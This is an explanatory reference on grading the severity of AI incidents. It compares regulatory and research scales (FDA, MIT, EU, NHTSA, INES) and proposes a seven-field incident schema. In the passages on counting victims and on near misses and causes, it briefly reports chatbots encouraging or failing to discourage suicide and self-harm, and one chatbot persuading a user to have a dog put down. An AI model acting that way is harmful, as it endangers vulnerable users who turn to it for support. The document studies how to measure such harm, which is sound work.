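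Legislators amended New York's RAISE Act in 2026 to use the same definition as California's law, replacing a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The shared definition should make the two states' reports easier to combine. Both laws cover only frontier models, so most incidents in the AIID, such as deepfake scams and self-driving car crashes, would fall outside them. Booth (2026), in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, also notes that only the most serious incidents meet the EU and California thresholds.

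All of these laws also treat harm as a separate event. Gomez and colleagues argue that psychological harm from chatbots is more like an ongoing condition, with no clear beginning or end. They suggest adapting a method used by banks, which expect a certain amount of fraud and issue an alert when losses exceed a set limit. An AI company could likewise report when the share of users in distress rose above its usual level. Companies would first have to agree on what to count, since OpenAI and Anthropic currently publish figures on overlapping but different problems.

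The legal thresholds don't match the MIT levels either. California's threshold of 50 deaths falls in the middle of level 3, which runs from 1 to 99 deaths, and its threshold of $1 billion falls inside level 4. A reader who knew only an incident's MIT ratings often couldn't tell whether it had crossed the legal threshold. If the record included the number of deaths and injuries and the size of the loss, the reader could check the incident against either scheme.

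## Can one severity grade mean the same thing in different sectors?

One severity grade can mean nearly the same thing in different sectors if it covers a single kind of harm, such as injury, and everyone uses the same definitions. If it also covers lost money and unfair treatment, someone must decide how large a loss, or how much discrimination, is as bad as an injury. Such judgments are implicit in current scales and differ from one scale to another.

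The table below shows the grades four invented events would get under four schemes. These are the FDA's event types, the MIT scale, the EU's test for a "serious incident", and the injury field in the crash reports that companies with automated vehicles send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency. Where an event falls outside a scheme's legal scope, the table shows the grade it would get if the scheme applied.

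| Event | FDA event type | MIT level (1 to 5) | EU "serious incident" | NHTSA injury field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software misses a diagnosis, and the patient needs intensive care | Serious injury | 2, physical harm | Yes, serious harm to health | Serious |
| A self-driving car kills one person | Death | 3, physical harm | Yes, a death | Fatality |
| Criminals use a cloned voice to steal $2 million | No place | 3, financial loss | Unclear | No injuries reported |
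| A benefits algorithm discriminates against thousands of people | No place | 2 or 3, differential treatment or civil rights | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights | No injuries reported |

A single death falls in the top category for the FDA and NHTSA, but only at level 3 of 5 on the MIT scale. A loss of $1 million to $100 million is also level 3, so the fraud gets the same grade as the fatal crash and a higher grade than the case of the patient in intensive care.

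The FDA's event types don't cover the fraud or the discrimination. NHTSA's field would show "No injuries reported" for both, which is true but doesn't describe the harm. An AI incident database that copied either scheme would make incidents at banks and benefits offices look harmless.

The EU test covers more kinds of harm but gives only a yes-or-no answer. For the fraud, that answer depends on whether stolen money counts as "harm to property". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the EU definition excludes many harms that most people would call serious.

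### The injury field in crash reports

NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025), the guide to the agency's public crash data, defines the levels of a field called "Highest Injury Severity Alleged":

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Fatality | Someone died |
| Serious | Someone needed hospitalization or emergency treatment |
| Moderate | Someone sought other medical treatment |
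| Minor | Someone may have been hurt but needed no treatment |
| No injuries reported | Nobody reported or alleged an injury |
| Unknown | The company doesn't know |

The field covers alleged as well as confirmed injuries, so it requires about as little proof as the FDA's event type. It also separates "unknown" from "no injuries". Under NHTSA's 2025 version of the order, a company that learns something new about the severity of one of the more serious crashes must send an update by the middle of the next month. If a passenger dies two weeks after the crash, the grade should therefore change from "serious" to "fatality".

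The levels depend mostly on what treatment people received, which is fairly easy to check. The FDA's legal definition of serious injury depends on danger to life and permanent damage. The two definitions can put the same injuries in opposite orders:

| Injury | Serious injury under the FDA rule? | NHTSA level |
|---|---|---|
| Two nights in hospital for observation, never in danger, full recovery | No | Serious |
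| A cut that an emergency room closes with stitches | Probably not | Serious |
| Permanent hearing loss in one ear from an air bag, treated only by a family doctor | Yes | Moderate |

No table could convert one scale to the other, because the order reverses. An analyst would have to go back to the facts, such as whether the patient stayed in hospital and whether the damage was permanent.

The field also records only the worst injury in a crash, so a crash with one serious injury gets the same grade as a crash with thirty. Property damage has a separate field with the answers yes, no and unknown, so a scratched bumper and a burnt-out building would both be recorded as "yes".

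### Why averages and sums mislead

Severity levels are ordinal, meaning they have an order but no fixed distance between them. Higher levels are worse, but the step from level 3 to level 4 could be a thousand times as large as the step from level 2 to level 3. Averaging the level numbers treats the steps as equal.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* chart does this with forecasts from a survey of experts. For each AI risk, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels, according to how likely they thought each one was. The chart then multiplies each level's number by its probability and adds up the results. This is its worked example:

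0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

An average score of 2.55 falls between "minor" and "substantial". But level 5 for physical harm means more than a million deaths, so a 5% chance of it adds more than 50,000 to the expected death toll. The average doesn't reflect this because it counts the worst level as only five times as bad as the mildest.

An average can even put two groups of incidents in the wrong order. In this example, group A has one incident at level 1 and one at level 4, while group B has two at level 3:

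| Numbers given to levels 1 to 5 | Average of A | Average of B | Apparently worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.5 | 3 | B |
| 1, 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000 | 500.5 | 100 | A |

Both sets of numbers keep the levels in the right order, so ordinal data alone cannot show which group is worse.

Adding up scores across types of harm has the same problem. On the MIT scale with ten types of harm, an incident that killed one person and did no other harm would score 3 for physical harm and 1 for each of the other nine types, a total of 12. An incident with a severe injury, a $20,000 loss and a leak of 500 people's data would score 2 for three types and 1 for the other seven, a total of 13, so it would rank as more severe than the death.

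It is safer to report how many incidents reach each level, or what share reach level 3 or above. Those figures don't depend on how far apart the levels are.

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) makes a good case for ranking harms without exact scores, because the numbers people assign to AI harm are often arbitrary. It proposes a measure called AIH that uses only the order of the severity levels. Giudici and colleagues later applied AIH to the MIT tracker's ratings.

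AIH doesn't fully avoid the problem, though, because it spaces the ranks evenly, which makes it a rescaled average of the ranks. Vei and colleagues acknowledge that it is a linear transformation of an older index based on average rank. If every incident were rated 1 on the tracker's observed scale of 0 to 5, AIH would be exactly 0.25. Direct environmental harm, where nearly every rating is 1, has an AIH of 0.2499. A ranking by AIH can therefore mislead in the same way as a ranking by average level.

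### Choosing the highest level

Mylius, who created the MIT scale, intended it only as a relative measure within each type of harm. But in the survey behind the chart, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), MIT FutureTech had 272 experts use the scale and told them to use the highest level if a risk could cause several types of harm.

That instruction works only if each level is equally severe in every sector, which Mylius expressly does not claim. If an AI failure might kill 50 people and bring down a region's power grid, the deaths are level 3 and the grid failure is level 4. An expert who follows the instruction gives the event a 4, which is correct only if losing the grid is worse than 50 deaths.

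*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that such comparisons require difficult judgments, such as how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. The scale already implies an answer, because it puts both voter suppression and 1 to 99 deaths at level 3. An expert who thought voter suppression was as bad as 1,000 deaths could not record that.

Mixing different kinds of harm also makes the survey's results harder to interpret. MIT Sloan's summary describes catastrophic risks from AI as far above standard thresholds for tolerable risk, but "catastrophic" in the survey could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a total surveillance state. A threshold designed for deaths might not suit the other two.

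### Comparing within one type of harm

The simplest way to avoid these judgments is to compare deaths with deaths and dollars with dollars. A death in a hospital and a death on the road are the same outcome, so an analyst can count both without putting a dollar value on a life.

This is the most reliable method available, but it still takes a lot of work. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) compared automated-vehicle crashes in NHTSA's database with human-driver crashes in a national sample of police-reported crashes, using data from 2021 to 2024. Companies have to report many automated-vehicle crashes that are too minor for a police report, so Jang first had to remove the mild crashes from the NHTSA data.

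One filter kept a crash only if it caused an injury above a set level, deployed an air bag or led to a tow. The tow was a poor sign of severity, because fleet operators tow an automated vehicle that cannot resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. In the full set of reports, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

When any tow counted, sideswipes between vehicles going the same way made up 2.2 times as large a share of crashes for automated vehicles as for human drivers. That ratio fell to about a third when only a tow of the other vehicle counted.

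Empty cars also distorted the comparison. Someone was hurt in 28.1% of the driverless crashes and 65.6% of the crashes with human drivers, a gap of 37.5 percentage points. But 87 of the 167 driverless cars had no passenger. Among the 80 that did, someone was hurt in 43.8% of crashes, which reduces the gap to 21.8 points. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity, although trips with passengers may also differ in route, time and speed.

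In principle, every injury grade in that comparison could be correct. If an empty car hits a wall, "no injuries" is the right label. But an analyst can learn little from that label about what the crash would have done to a passenger, so they also need to know whether anyone was in the car.

Narrow comparisons can also have too few cases. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026), a study that predicts injuries in automated-vehicle crashes, combined moderate, serious and fatal injuries because it had so few records at the higher levels. The combined class groups injuries that led to a visit to a family doctor with deaths.

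The main objection is that people want to compare different kinds of harm, and this method doesn't let them. They can use it to find out whether AI has killed more people in hospitals or on roads, but not whether the $2 million fraud was worse than the missed diagnosis.

### Shared thresholds

A committee could instead decide what counts as level 3 for each type of harm, and try to make all the level 3s equally bad. Editors would then only have to look up the threshold, and anyone who disagreed with it could see what to dispute. This is probably the most practical way to put injuries and losses on one scale.

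The difficulty is that every pair of thresholds implies a price for a death. The MIT scale was not meant to set one, but anyone who compares its levels across columns is using these prices:

| MIT level | Fewest deaths | Smallest financial loss | Implied loss per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 4 | 100 | $100 million | $1 million |
| 5 | Just over 1 million | $100 billion | About $100,000 |

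At level 5, the scale equates a death with a tenth as much money as it does at lower levels. The thresholds in California's SB 53 ($1 billion in damage, or 50 people dead or seriously injured) imply a much higher value, about $20 million per person. A committee could choose one value and apply it at every level, but it would have to defend that value in public.

Thresholds also exaggerate small differences at the boundaries. On the MIT scale, 99 deaths are level 3 and 100 are level 4.

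Discrimination is even harder to grade because there is no obvious number to base a threshold on. MIT's civil rights category puts "severe restrictions affecting thousands" at level 2 and "major" violations affecting thousands at level 3, so the benefits algorithm could get either grade.

### Healthy life-years and money

A common unit would replace levels with quantities that people can add and average. This works well when all the harm comes from one hazard. For example, under the International Atomic Energy Agency's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), experts convert each substance in a large radioactive release into the amount of iodine-131 that would give people the same effective dose of radiation. The conversion is possible because dose is a physical quantity that all the substances share.

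For injuries, the closest equivalent is the healthy life-year, which counts a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less. If the person who dies in the crash is 40 and would have lived in good health to 80, the loss is 40 healthy years. If the patient with the missed diagnosis spends three weeks in intensive care and recovers completely, the loss is at most 0.06 of a year. By this measure, the death is about 700 times as bad, although the two events are only one level apart on the MIT scale.

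The estimate depends heavily on what happens later. If the patient's lungs never fully recover and her health is 20% worse for the next 30 years, she loses another 6 healthy years, about 100 times the original loss. A journalist writing about the case in its first week could not have known this, nor could an editor relying on the article.

The method also gives the death of an 80-year-old much less weight than the death of a 20-year-old. Some people find this reasonable because the younger person loses more years of life, while others think every death should count the same.

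To include the fraud, someone has to put a price on a healthy year, and the result depends heavily on that price. For illustration, at $50,000 a year, the $2 million loss equals 40 healthy years, so the fraud is as bad as the death of the 40-year-old. At $200,000, the loss equals 10 healthy years, so the fraud is a quarter as bad.

Converting every harm into money has the same problem in reverse. For the benefits algorithm, an economist could add up the lost payments and perhaps the illness that followed, but the total would leave out the wrong of being treated worse than one's neighbours unless someone put a price on that too. Converting harms into money can also be unfair. If the price of an injury depends on what people would pay to avoid it, injuries to rich people will seem worse because rich people can pay more.

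A common unit is therefore most useful for a detailed study of a few well-documented incidents. It is much less suitable as a field that an editor fills in from three press articles, because the result would look far more precise than the evidence justifies.

### The worst of several ratings

The nuclear industry combines different kinds of evidence by rating each one separately and using the highest rating. Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed this method in 1990 for the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), in which more than 60 countries take part. INES has seven levels, plus a level 0 for events with no safety significance. Its designers wanted each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

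Officials consider an event in three areas:

| Area | What officials consider |
|---|---|
| People and the environment | Doses of radiation to people, or the amount of radioactive material released |
| Barriers and controls | Failures inside large facilities, such as a melted reactor core whose radiation stays inside the building |
| Defence in depth | Safeguards that failed, even though nobody came to harm |

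An event's overall rating is the highest of the three ratings. One death from radiation is level 4, the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is level 5, and the 1986 Chernobyl accident is level 7.

The INES method has clear advantages. A very bad result in one area cannot be hidden by an average, as it can in the "expected severity" chart. INES also ranks near misses below deaths, unlike the first CSET taxonomy, because it limits events with no actual consequences to level 3. Officials can issue a provisional rating while facts are missing, then publish a final one and explain any difference.

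But combining three areas works in INES partly because they all concern the same hazard. A melted core matters because radiation might escape and hurt people. The link between a $2 million theft and a death is much weaker, so even if a database took the worst rating, someone would still have to decide which losses are as severe as which injuries.

INES also has a narrow scope. It excludes deliberate acts, which would rule out the voice-cloning fraud and many other AI incidents. If a worker at a nuclear plant dies in an ordinary fall, the death has no INES rating. The 2009 manual also excludes harm to patients from radiation during medical procedures, so the FDA could count a fatal overdose from a radiotherapy machine as a "death" even though it would have no INES rating.

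Even within the nuclear industry, the IAEA warns against using INES to compare the safety of facilities, organizations or countries. Countries have different rules for announcing minor events, officials may disagree about whether an event is level 0 or level 1, and serious events are too rare for useful statistics. The IAEA designed the scale to help the public understand individual events, which is much easier than comparing AI harm in medicine and finance.

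Taking the worst rating also makes errors more common as the number of categories grows. In a harmless incident, all ten MIT ratings should be 1. If each has an independent 5% chance of being too high, the chance that at least one is too high is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

With INES's three areas, it would be about 14%. The rule also leaves out harm that accumulates across categories, such as the harm from the sexualised Grok images.

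The worst rating is still a sensible way to decide which incidents to read first, since a few false alarms do little damage. A database that uses it should also keep the separate ratings, so that readers can see whether a 3 stands for a death or a loss.

### The number of people harmed

All four methods need a rule for harm to more than one person. A faulty machine that seriously injured 30 people would get 30 severity grades on the FDA's forms, while a bus crash with 30 serious injuries would get only one from NHTSA's field. The MIT scale uses the total loss, which can hide large differences in how much each victim suffers:

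| Who loses the $2 million | Loss per victim | MIT level for the whole fraud | MIT level with one record per victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bank | $2 million | 3 | 3 |
| 10 families | $200,000 | 3 | 2 |
| 5,000 customers | $400 | 3 | 1 |

The 10 families probably suffer most, because many of them would lose their savings or their home. A grade based on the total loss would rate the three frauds equally, and one based on the loss per victim would rate the bank's highest, even though losing $200,000 hurts a family far more than losing $2 million hurts a large bank. Readers could see this difference if the database recorded the number of victims, how much each one lost and whether they were people or companies.

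Victims are hard to count from news reports. Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to search the AIID for cases in which chatbots had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. The model found 12 matching incidents for 2025 and estimated that they contained between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of these instances came from two records that summarised problems across many users. Six of the other records each described one person's suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts.

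Each level of severity needs its own count. Counting records would give a report about thousands of conversations the same weight as a report of one person's death. If all instances were counted together instead, deaths, or six people in grave danger, would be hard to notice among thousands of bad replies.

### Harm with no single event

Discrimination by the benefits algorithm, like some faults in medical AI, may show up only when someone compares thousands of decisions, so there may be no single event to grade. Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from AI companies for harms that are too widespread, private or diffuse for incident reports.

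They begin with a precise question that names the people at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the harm to count and the period. For chatbots, they ask in how many conversations with US users seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm the chatbot encouraged those thoughts or failed to discourage them. Everyone then counts the same thing, so nobody has to choose a severity level for each conversation.

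Their estimates were:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful or inadequate reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share | 60% | 33% |

The number of bad replies rose by about two-thirds, while their share of all replies fell by almost half. A severity grade on individual incidents could not have shown either trend. The figures are rough because Mengesha and colleagues extrapolated from OpenAI's data on ChatGPT to every other chatbot. When they allowed for uncertainty, they found only a 59% probability that use was growing while harm per conversation fell. Most of the remaining probability was that the trend had no clear classification.

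The same approach could work for the benefits algorithm. An auditor could calculate what share of eligible families in each ethnic group lost payments in a year because the algorithm wrongly flagged them. If the share was 2% in one group and 6% in another, the auditor could see the difference without having to prove it from any single refusal. The auditor would need the agency's records and a way to check which refusals were wrong, and press reports rarely provide either.

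## Which FDA mechanisms would make an AI severity field comparable?

Four of the FDA's mechanisms would help people in different sectors grade the same harm the same way: written thresholds, separate codes for "no harm" and "not known", separate fields for the harm and its cause, and broad codes divided into finer ones. A separate category for near misses would also help if it were altered. Revising codes, promising that a report is not an admission, and collecting reports from several parties give coders better facts, but they don't make two coders agree about the same facts.

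A mechanism makes the severity field comparable if trained coders (people who turn written accounts into labels) in two sectors would give the same event the same value. For example, if an infusion pump puts one woman in hospital for two nights and a self-driving car does the same to another, a hospital safety officer and a road-safety analyst should record the same outcome for both women.

### Written thresholds

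The FDA's definition of a serious injury has written conditions, such as permanent damage or a threat to life, and a coder can check a report against them. Any sector could write such conditions, but they don't guarantee agreement. *Differences in the perception of harm assessment among nurses* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2020) asked 287 nurses at two South Korean hospitals to grade nine scenarios on a seven-level scale. Almost all the nurses had had patient-safety training, but their agreement was low (kappa 0.21). For a mislabelled specimen, 110 nurses chose "moderate harm", 66 chose "severe harm" and 103 chose the top level, which covers errors that may have contributed to a death.

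The definitions probably caused some of this disagreement, because they combined several facts. "Moderate" meant temporary harm that needed treatment, and "severe" meant permanent harm that also needed a hospital stay. A permanent injury without a hospital stay fit neither definition. A threshold is easier to apply if it depends on a single fact, such as whether a hospital admitted the patient.

The FDA's thresholds don't work outside medicine because they all concern the body. Each type of harm needs its own levels, based on facts that a coder can find in an ordinary account of an incident. A coder can tell from such an account that someone lost a benefit payment, but two careful coders can easily disagree about whether it describes "systemic discrimination".

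The type of harm should also have its own field, because people tend to agree more about what happened than about how bad it was. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, measured agreement among four annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic related to kappa that works for any number of annotators. Alpha was 0.86 for the kind of disability a prompt concerned, but 0.43 to 0.56 for severity. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 AI incidents involving children and reached an alpha of 0.73 for the category of harm.

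### Near misses

The FDA's "malfunction" label separates failures that could have hurt someone from deaths and serious injuries, and an AI database needs the same separation. The label itself would not work, because it can also cover an event that did some harm, and because an AI system can do harm without malfunctioning. A field with the values "actual" and "potential" would be clearer. The AIAAIC data that Vei and colleagues analysed already has such a field.

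Without such a field, coders need another way to handle harm that may not have happened. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) assumed the worst whenever a report didn't establish whether anyone had been harmed. In one case, a chatbot had convinced a user to have a dog put down, and the paper coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong and had caused the user significant harm. Coders could apply that rule consistently, but readers of the data could not tell confirmed harm from assumed harm.

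Grading how bad a near miss could have been is harder. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system*, a study of errors in prescribing for children, three pharmacists practised on the same patient records and discussed their differences. They then reached a kappa of at least 0.76 on the potential severity of each error. But they shared a profession and were grading one kind of mistake. Jiao and colleagues' coders, whose incidents ranged from toys to school security, reached only 0.58 when they flagged those with a plausible worst case.

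Severity levels should be easier to compare if coders record what would most likely have happened had the last safeguard failed, rather than the worst outcome they can imagine. If a nurse stopped a pump in time to prevent an overdose, the nurse was the last safeguard, so the coder would record the likely effect of the overdose. If the account doesn't give enough information to judge this, the level should be "not known".

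### "No harm" and "not known"

AI incident databases could use the FDA's separate codes for "no harm" and "not known" almost unchanged. The codes easily pass the test of comparability because a coder in any sector can check whether an account says that nobody was harmed. Mengesha and colleagues list treating missing data as an absence of harm among the four main problems with counting AI incidents.

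The rule must be stricter than in medicine, though, because a journalist has no duty to report what happened to everyone involved. Coders should use "no harm" only if the source states that there was none, and "not known" if it doesn't say. They should grade a type of harm only if the account mentions it or gives a reason to suspect it. For example, an article about a biased hiring tool probably won't mention physical injuries, but coders shouldn't record the applicants' injuries as "not known".

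### What happened, who was hurt and why

Separate fields for the harm and its cause would help because people can agree about an injury while disagreeing about who was to blame. Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed somewhat more on the category of harm than on what had failed (alpha = 0.67). If a severity grade depended on the cause, that extra disagreement would affect the grade too.

The field that identifies who was harmed needs more change. In a device report, that person is usually the patient, but AI often harms people who never used it. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nude images. A form that counted only harmed users would have recorded no victims there. An AI incident record should count everyone harmed, separately for each level of harm.

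### Revisions, admissions and several reporters

IMDRF expects reporters to change their codes as they learn more. In one of its examples, a wheelchair fails and its user falls. The first report is coded as a suspected brain haemorrhage, and a later one changes the code to concussion. This works because the manufacturer has to follow up. An AI incident database usually depends on journalists, who may write about the accident but not about the diagnosis a month later.

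Revising grades can make sectors less comparable if one sector gets more follow-up than another. A database should therefore date every grade and keep the old ones. Analysts could then compare medical and transport incidents by the grades they had at the same time after the event, such as 90 days.

The FDA's no-admission rule lets a company report an event without accepting blame. Companies may disclose more because of it, but it doesn't affect how a coder reads the report, so it would not make severity ratings comparable on its own. It would do little for a database built from press articles. A volunteer database could print a similar statement on its submission form, but companies would probably get little protection without a law.

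Independent reporters are more useful, because each may know something that the others don't. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents. But reporters may grade the same event differently. In *The incidence of avoidable healthcare-associated harm in prisons in England*, family doctors and the study team agreed in only 69% of 335 cases on whether avoidable harm had occurred (kappa 0.37). The doctors often saw harm where the team saw poor care that had hurt nobody.

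An AI database should keep both grades and show who chose each one. It should also link all reports of the same event, unlike MAUDE, where one death can appear in four records. Matching reports seems feasible, at least in hospitals. *Getting the whole story* compared patients' complaints with staff reports, and its two coders disagreed about only one of 41 matches.

### Broad codes with finer ones beneath

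IMDRF's codes form a hierarchy, so an analyst can count all "breaks" together or look only at cases where the material broke into fragments. Manufacturers that need more detail may add their own codes for internal use, as long as each one falls under an existing reportable code.

Codes with broad and finer levels would suit AI incidents very well. Everyone could use the same broad level, such as "admitted to hospital", while a road-safety agency added finer codes for the type of injury and a hospital added codes for the type of ward. Coders in the two sectors would need to agree only on the broad level. The finer codes must never change the meaning of the broad level, and analysts who compare sectors should ignore them unless both sectors use the same ones.

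### What not to copy

The FDA lets the manufacturer decide what went wrong with its own device, and an AI database should not give developers the same control. A developer often has the only logs, so its explanation is valuable. The database should record that explanation as the developer's view, next to any explanation from a victim, a regulator or an outside researcher.

A database also shouldn't wait for proof of the cause before it records the harm, as IMDRF's guide tells reporters to do for health effects. Paeth and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know what would have happened without the AI system. Jiao and colleagues discuss a 14-year-old who died by suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot. They sensibly code the harm as loss of life, because that is the reported outcome, and record the chatbot's suspected role in a separate field. If they had waited for proof,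 the most serious harm in the case might never have appeared in the data.

The FDA's exemption for harmless user errors would be a particularly bad rule for AI. Someone would have to decide whether the user was at fault before deciding whether to record the event, and people are not very consistent at judging this. The line between improper and malicious use was one of the two that Jiao and colleagues' coders agreed on least. A near miss should go into the database whether the mistake was the user's or the system's.

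### A proposed schema

The schema below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it. It has seven fields:

| Field | Values |
|---|---|
| Harm type | Health, money, rights, and others as needed |
| Outcome level | A level from the list for that harm type, "no harm" or "not known" |
| Number affected | An exact number, a range or "not known" |
| Actual or potential | "Actual", "potential" or "not known" |
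| Certainty | "Documented", "reported" or "inferred" |
| Assigned by | The role of whoever chose the level, such as editor, company, regulator or language model, with the date |
| Source | Where the facts came from, such as a press article, company report, court record or victim |

An incident can have several entries, one for each combination of harm type and level. If a crash kills one person and puts three in hospital, it gets two health entries, one for the death with a count of 1 and one for the hospitalizations with a count of 3. Each person counts only at the worst level they reached for that type of harm.

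"Certainty" describes the evidence for the outcome, not for its cause. An outcome is "documented" if the coder has seen a record from someone with a duty to check, such as a hospital or a court. It is "reported" if a person, company or news outlet states it, and "inferred" if the coder worked it out from other facts. The cause belongs in fields outside this schema.

Here are levels for three types of harm, from mildest to worst:

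| Harm type | Outcome levels | Optional finer code |
|---|---|---|
| Health | Hurt but untreated; treated without admission; admitted to hospital; intensive care; died | Is the damage permanent? |
| Money, per victim | Under $1,000; $1,000 to under $10,000; $10,000 to under $100,000; $100,000 or more | Is the victim a person or an organisation? |
| Rights | Insulted or misdescribed; wrongly accused or singled out for checks; refused or lost a benefit, job, loan or service; detained, evicted or separated from family | Did one group suffer more than others? |

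The levels have names instead of numbers, so nobody can average them or assume that level 3 for money is as bad as level 3 for health. The health levels are based on the treatment a person received because that is easy to check, even though some hospitals admit people more readily than others. The finer code for permanent damage covers cases that would seem less serious if judged by treatment alone, such as permanent hearing loss that only a family doctor treated.

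The order of the rights levels is the most debatable part. In another of Jiao and colleagues' cases, armed officers handcuffed a student near Baltimore after a weapons detector misidentified a bag of chips as a gun. Losing a job may be worse than a detention like that, but coders can agree that police detained the student without settling which is worse. Privacy, psychological harm and environmental damage would each need their own levels, and psychological harm would probably be the hardest to define.

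### Two completed records

IMDRF's pneumonia example needs two entries. One is for the patient whose pneumonia the software missed, and the other is for similar patients whose X-rays the same version may have misread:

| Field | The patient | Other patients with the same lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Health | Health |
| Outcome level | Intensive care | Not known |
| Number affected | 1 | Not known |
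| Actual or potential | Actual | Not known |
| Certainty | Reported | Inferred |
| Assigned by | Editor | Editor |
| Source | Manufacturer's report | Manufacturer's report |

The first entry records the intensive care, which IMDRF's health-impact codes leave out. The second shows that the fault may have affected other people and that somebody should check.

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a real case of a discriminating benefits algorithm. These entries use only the facts in Paeth and colleagues' account:

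| Field | Children | Accused families | Families' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm type | Rights | Rights | Money |
| Outcome level | Separated from family | Wrongly accused | Not known |
| Number affected | Not known ("many") | Not known | Not known |
| Actual or potential | Actual | Actual | Actual |
| Certainty | Reported | Reported | Reported |
| Assigned by | Editor | Editor | Editor |
| Source | Research paper | Research paper | Research paper |

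The finer code for both rights entries would record that one group suffered more than others, because Paeth and colleagues call the algorithm discriminatory. The algorithm only partly caused the false accusations against families, but that doesn't make a child's removal from home any less severe.

An official count of the families and their losses could greatly improve this record. Even without one, a hospital safety officer and a benefits auditor could probably fill in most of both records the same way, because nearly every value follows from a statement in the source. The records don't show whether the missed pneumonia or the false accusations did more harm.

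### The 2026 template from Sidhu and colleagues

Sidhu and colleagues designed their template for reports to an outside body, such as a regulator, whereas the schema is for grading an incident from whatever sources exist. The two overlap enough to compare:

| | Proposed schema | Template from Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of harm | One entry for each type and level | Eight boxes, with as many ticked as apply |
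| Level of harm | Written levels within each type | None, apart from a free-text description and the economic damage |
| Number affected | A count at each level | Total users and total non-users |
| Actual or potential | Separate field | None |
| Certainty | Given for each outcome | "Known", "estimated" or "unknown", for dates, numbers of people and economic damage |
| Who is responsible for the entry | Whoever assigned the level, and the source | The reporter's name, affiliation and role |
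| Cause | Outside the schema | Nine boxes, including user behaviour, model issues and "unknown" |
| Updates | A date on each grade | Linked initial, follow-up and final reports |

The template handles causes and updates better. A reporter can tick several contributing factors without choosing a main one, and must describe what the system did before explaining why. The template also counts people who were harmed without using the system, so it would include the girls in Almendralejo.

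The template's main weakness is that reporters can distinguish a mild injury from a fatal one only in free text. In their own monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues tell companies to record an incident's severity, but the template has no field for it. Near misses are also awkward to report, because the question about types of harm appears to be compulsory and has no box for "none". If a self-driving car stopped an inch from a pedestrian, the reporter would have to tick "physical harm" or "other".

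Combining the two is probably the best solution. Adding an outcome level and a choice between "actual" and "potential" to the template would fill its main gaps, and its linked reports would give database editors much better facts than the press does.

### The burden on volunteer editors

Volunteers already struggle to code incidents in detail. By 2024, people had applied the second CSET taxonomy to only 214 of the more than 750 incidents in the AIID. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with its form for reporting attacks on AI systems. Early readers called the form bureaucratic and said it required information that reporters didn't have.

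Coding seven fields is still a lot of work. If each incident took ten minutes, one person would need about 270 hours to code the 1,600 incidents in the MIT tracker, and an independent check by a second person would double that. A database could code only a random sample, which would be enough to compare sectors. A sample of 400 incidents would take two people about 130 hours combined.

Language models could also draft the entries. The MIT tracker's files already have fields for confidence, missing information and the number of people affected, according to Giudici and colleagues, so much of the schema would need only small changes to an existing program. Bieringer and colleagues found that ChatGPT agreed with human coders less than the humans agreed with each other (about 0.55 against 0.71, measured by the share of labels in common), but newer models did much better in the MIT pilot. People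 should still check a random sample of the drafts, and the "assigned by" field would show which grades came from a model.

### Missing facts in press reports

Press reports often lack the facts that coders need. Jiao and colleagues could not assign a category of individual harm to 112 of their 1,331 incidents (8.4%). The share of reports that coders could not grade for severity is probably higher, because Jiao and colleagues had already excluded reports with too little detail, and because choosing a level of harm takes more information than choosing a category.

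This is a good reason to have a "not known" code, but it also limits what anyone can do with the data. Suppose a database has 100 medical and 100 transport incidents:

| | Medicine | Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital admission or worse | 30 | 40 |
| Milder or no harm | 50 | 55 |
| Not known | 20 | 5 |
| Possible share with admission or worse | 30% to 50% | 40% to 45% |

The data can't show whether medical or transport incidents were more likely to lead to a hospital admission or worse. Among cases of known severity, 38% of the medical incidents and 42% of the transport incidents did. But if all 20 unknown medical cases were serious, medicine would have the higher share. A single severity score that counted unknown cases as "negligible" would hide this uncertainty.

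The schema can't correct for incidents that the press never reports. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports contain too many sudden, dramatic events and too few slow or widespread ones. Sectors whose failures are dramatic will therefore still look worse than they are.

### Readers who want one number

Most readers would rather see one number than several entries, and for some purposes they can have one. A regulator can sort incidents by deaths, and an insurer can sort them by financial loss. For a general reading list, readers could sort by a published formula that weights each level. The website should show the entries beside the score and let readers change the weights to see how much the order depends on them.

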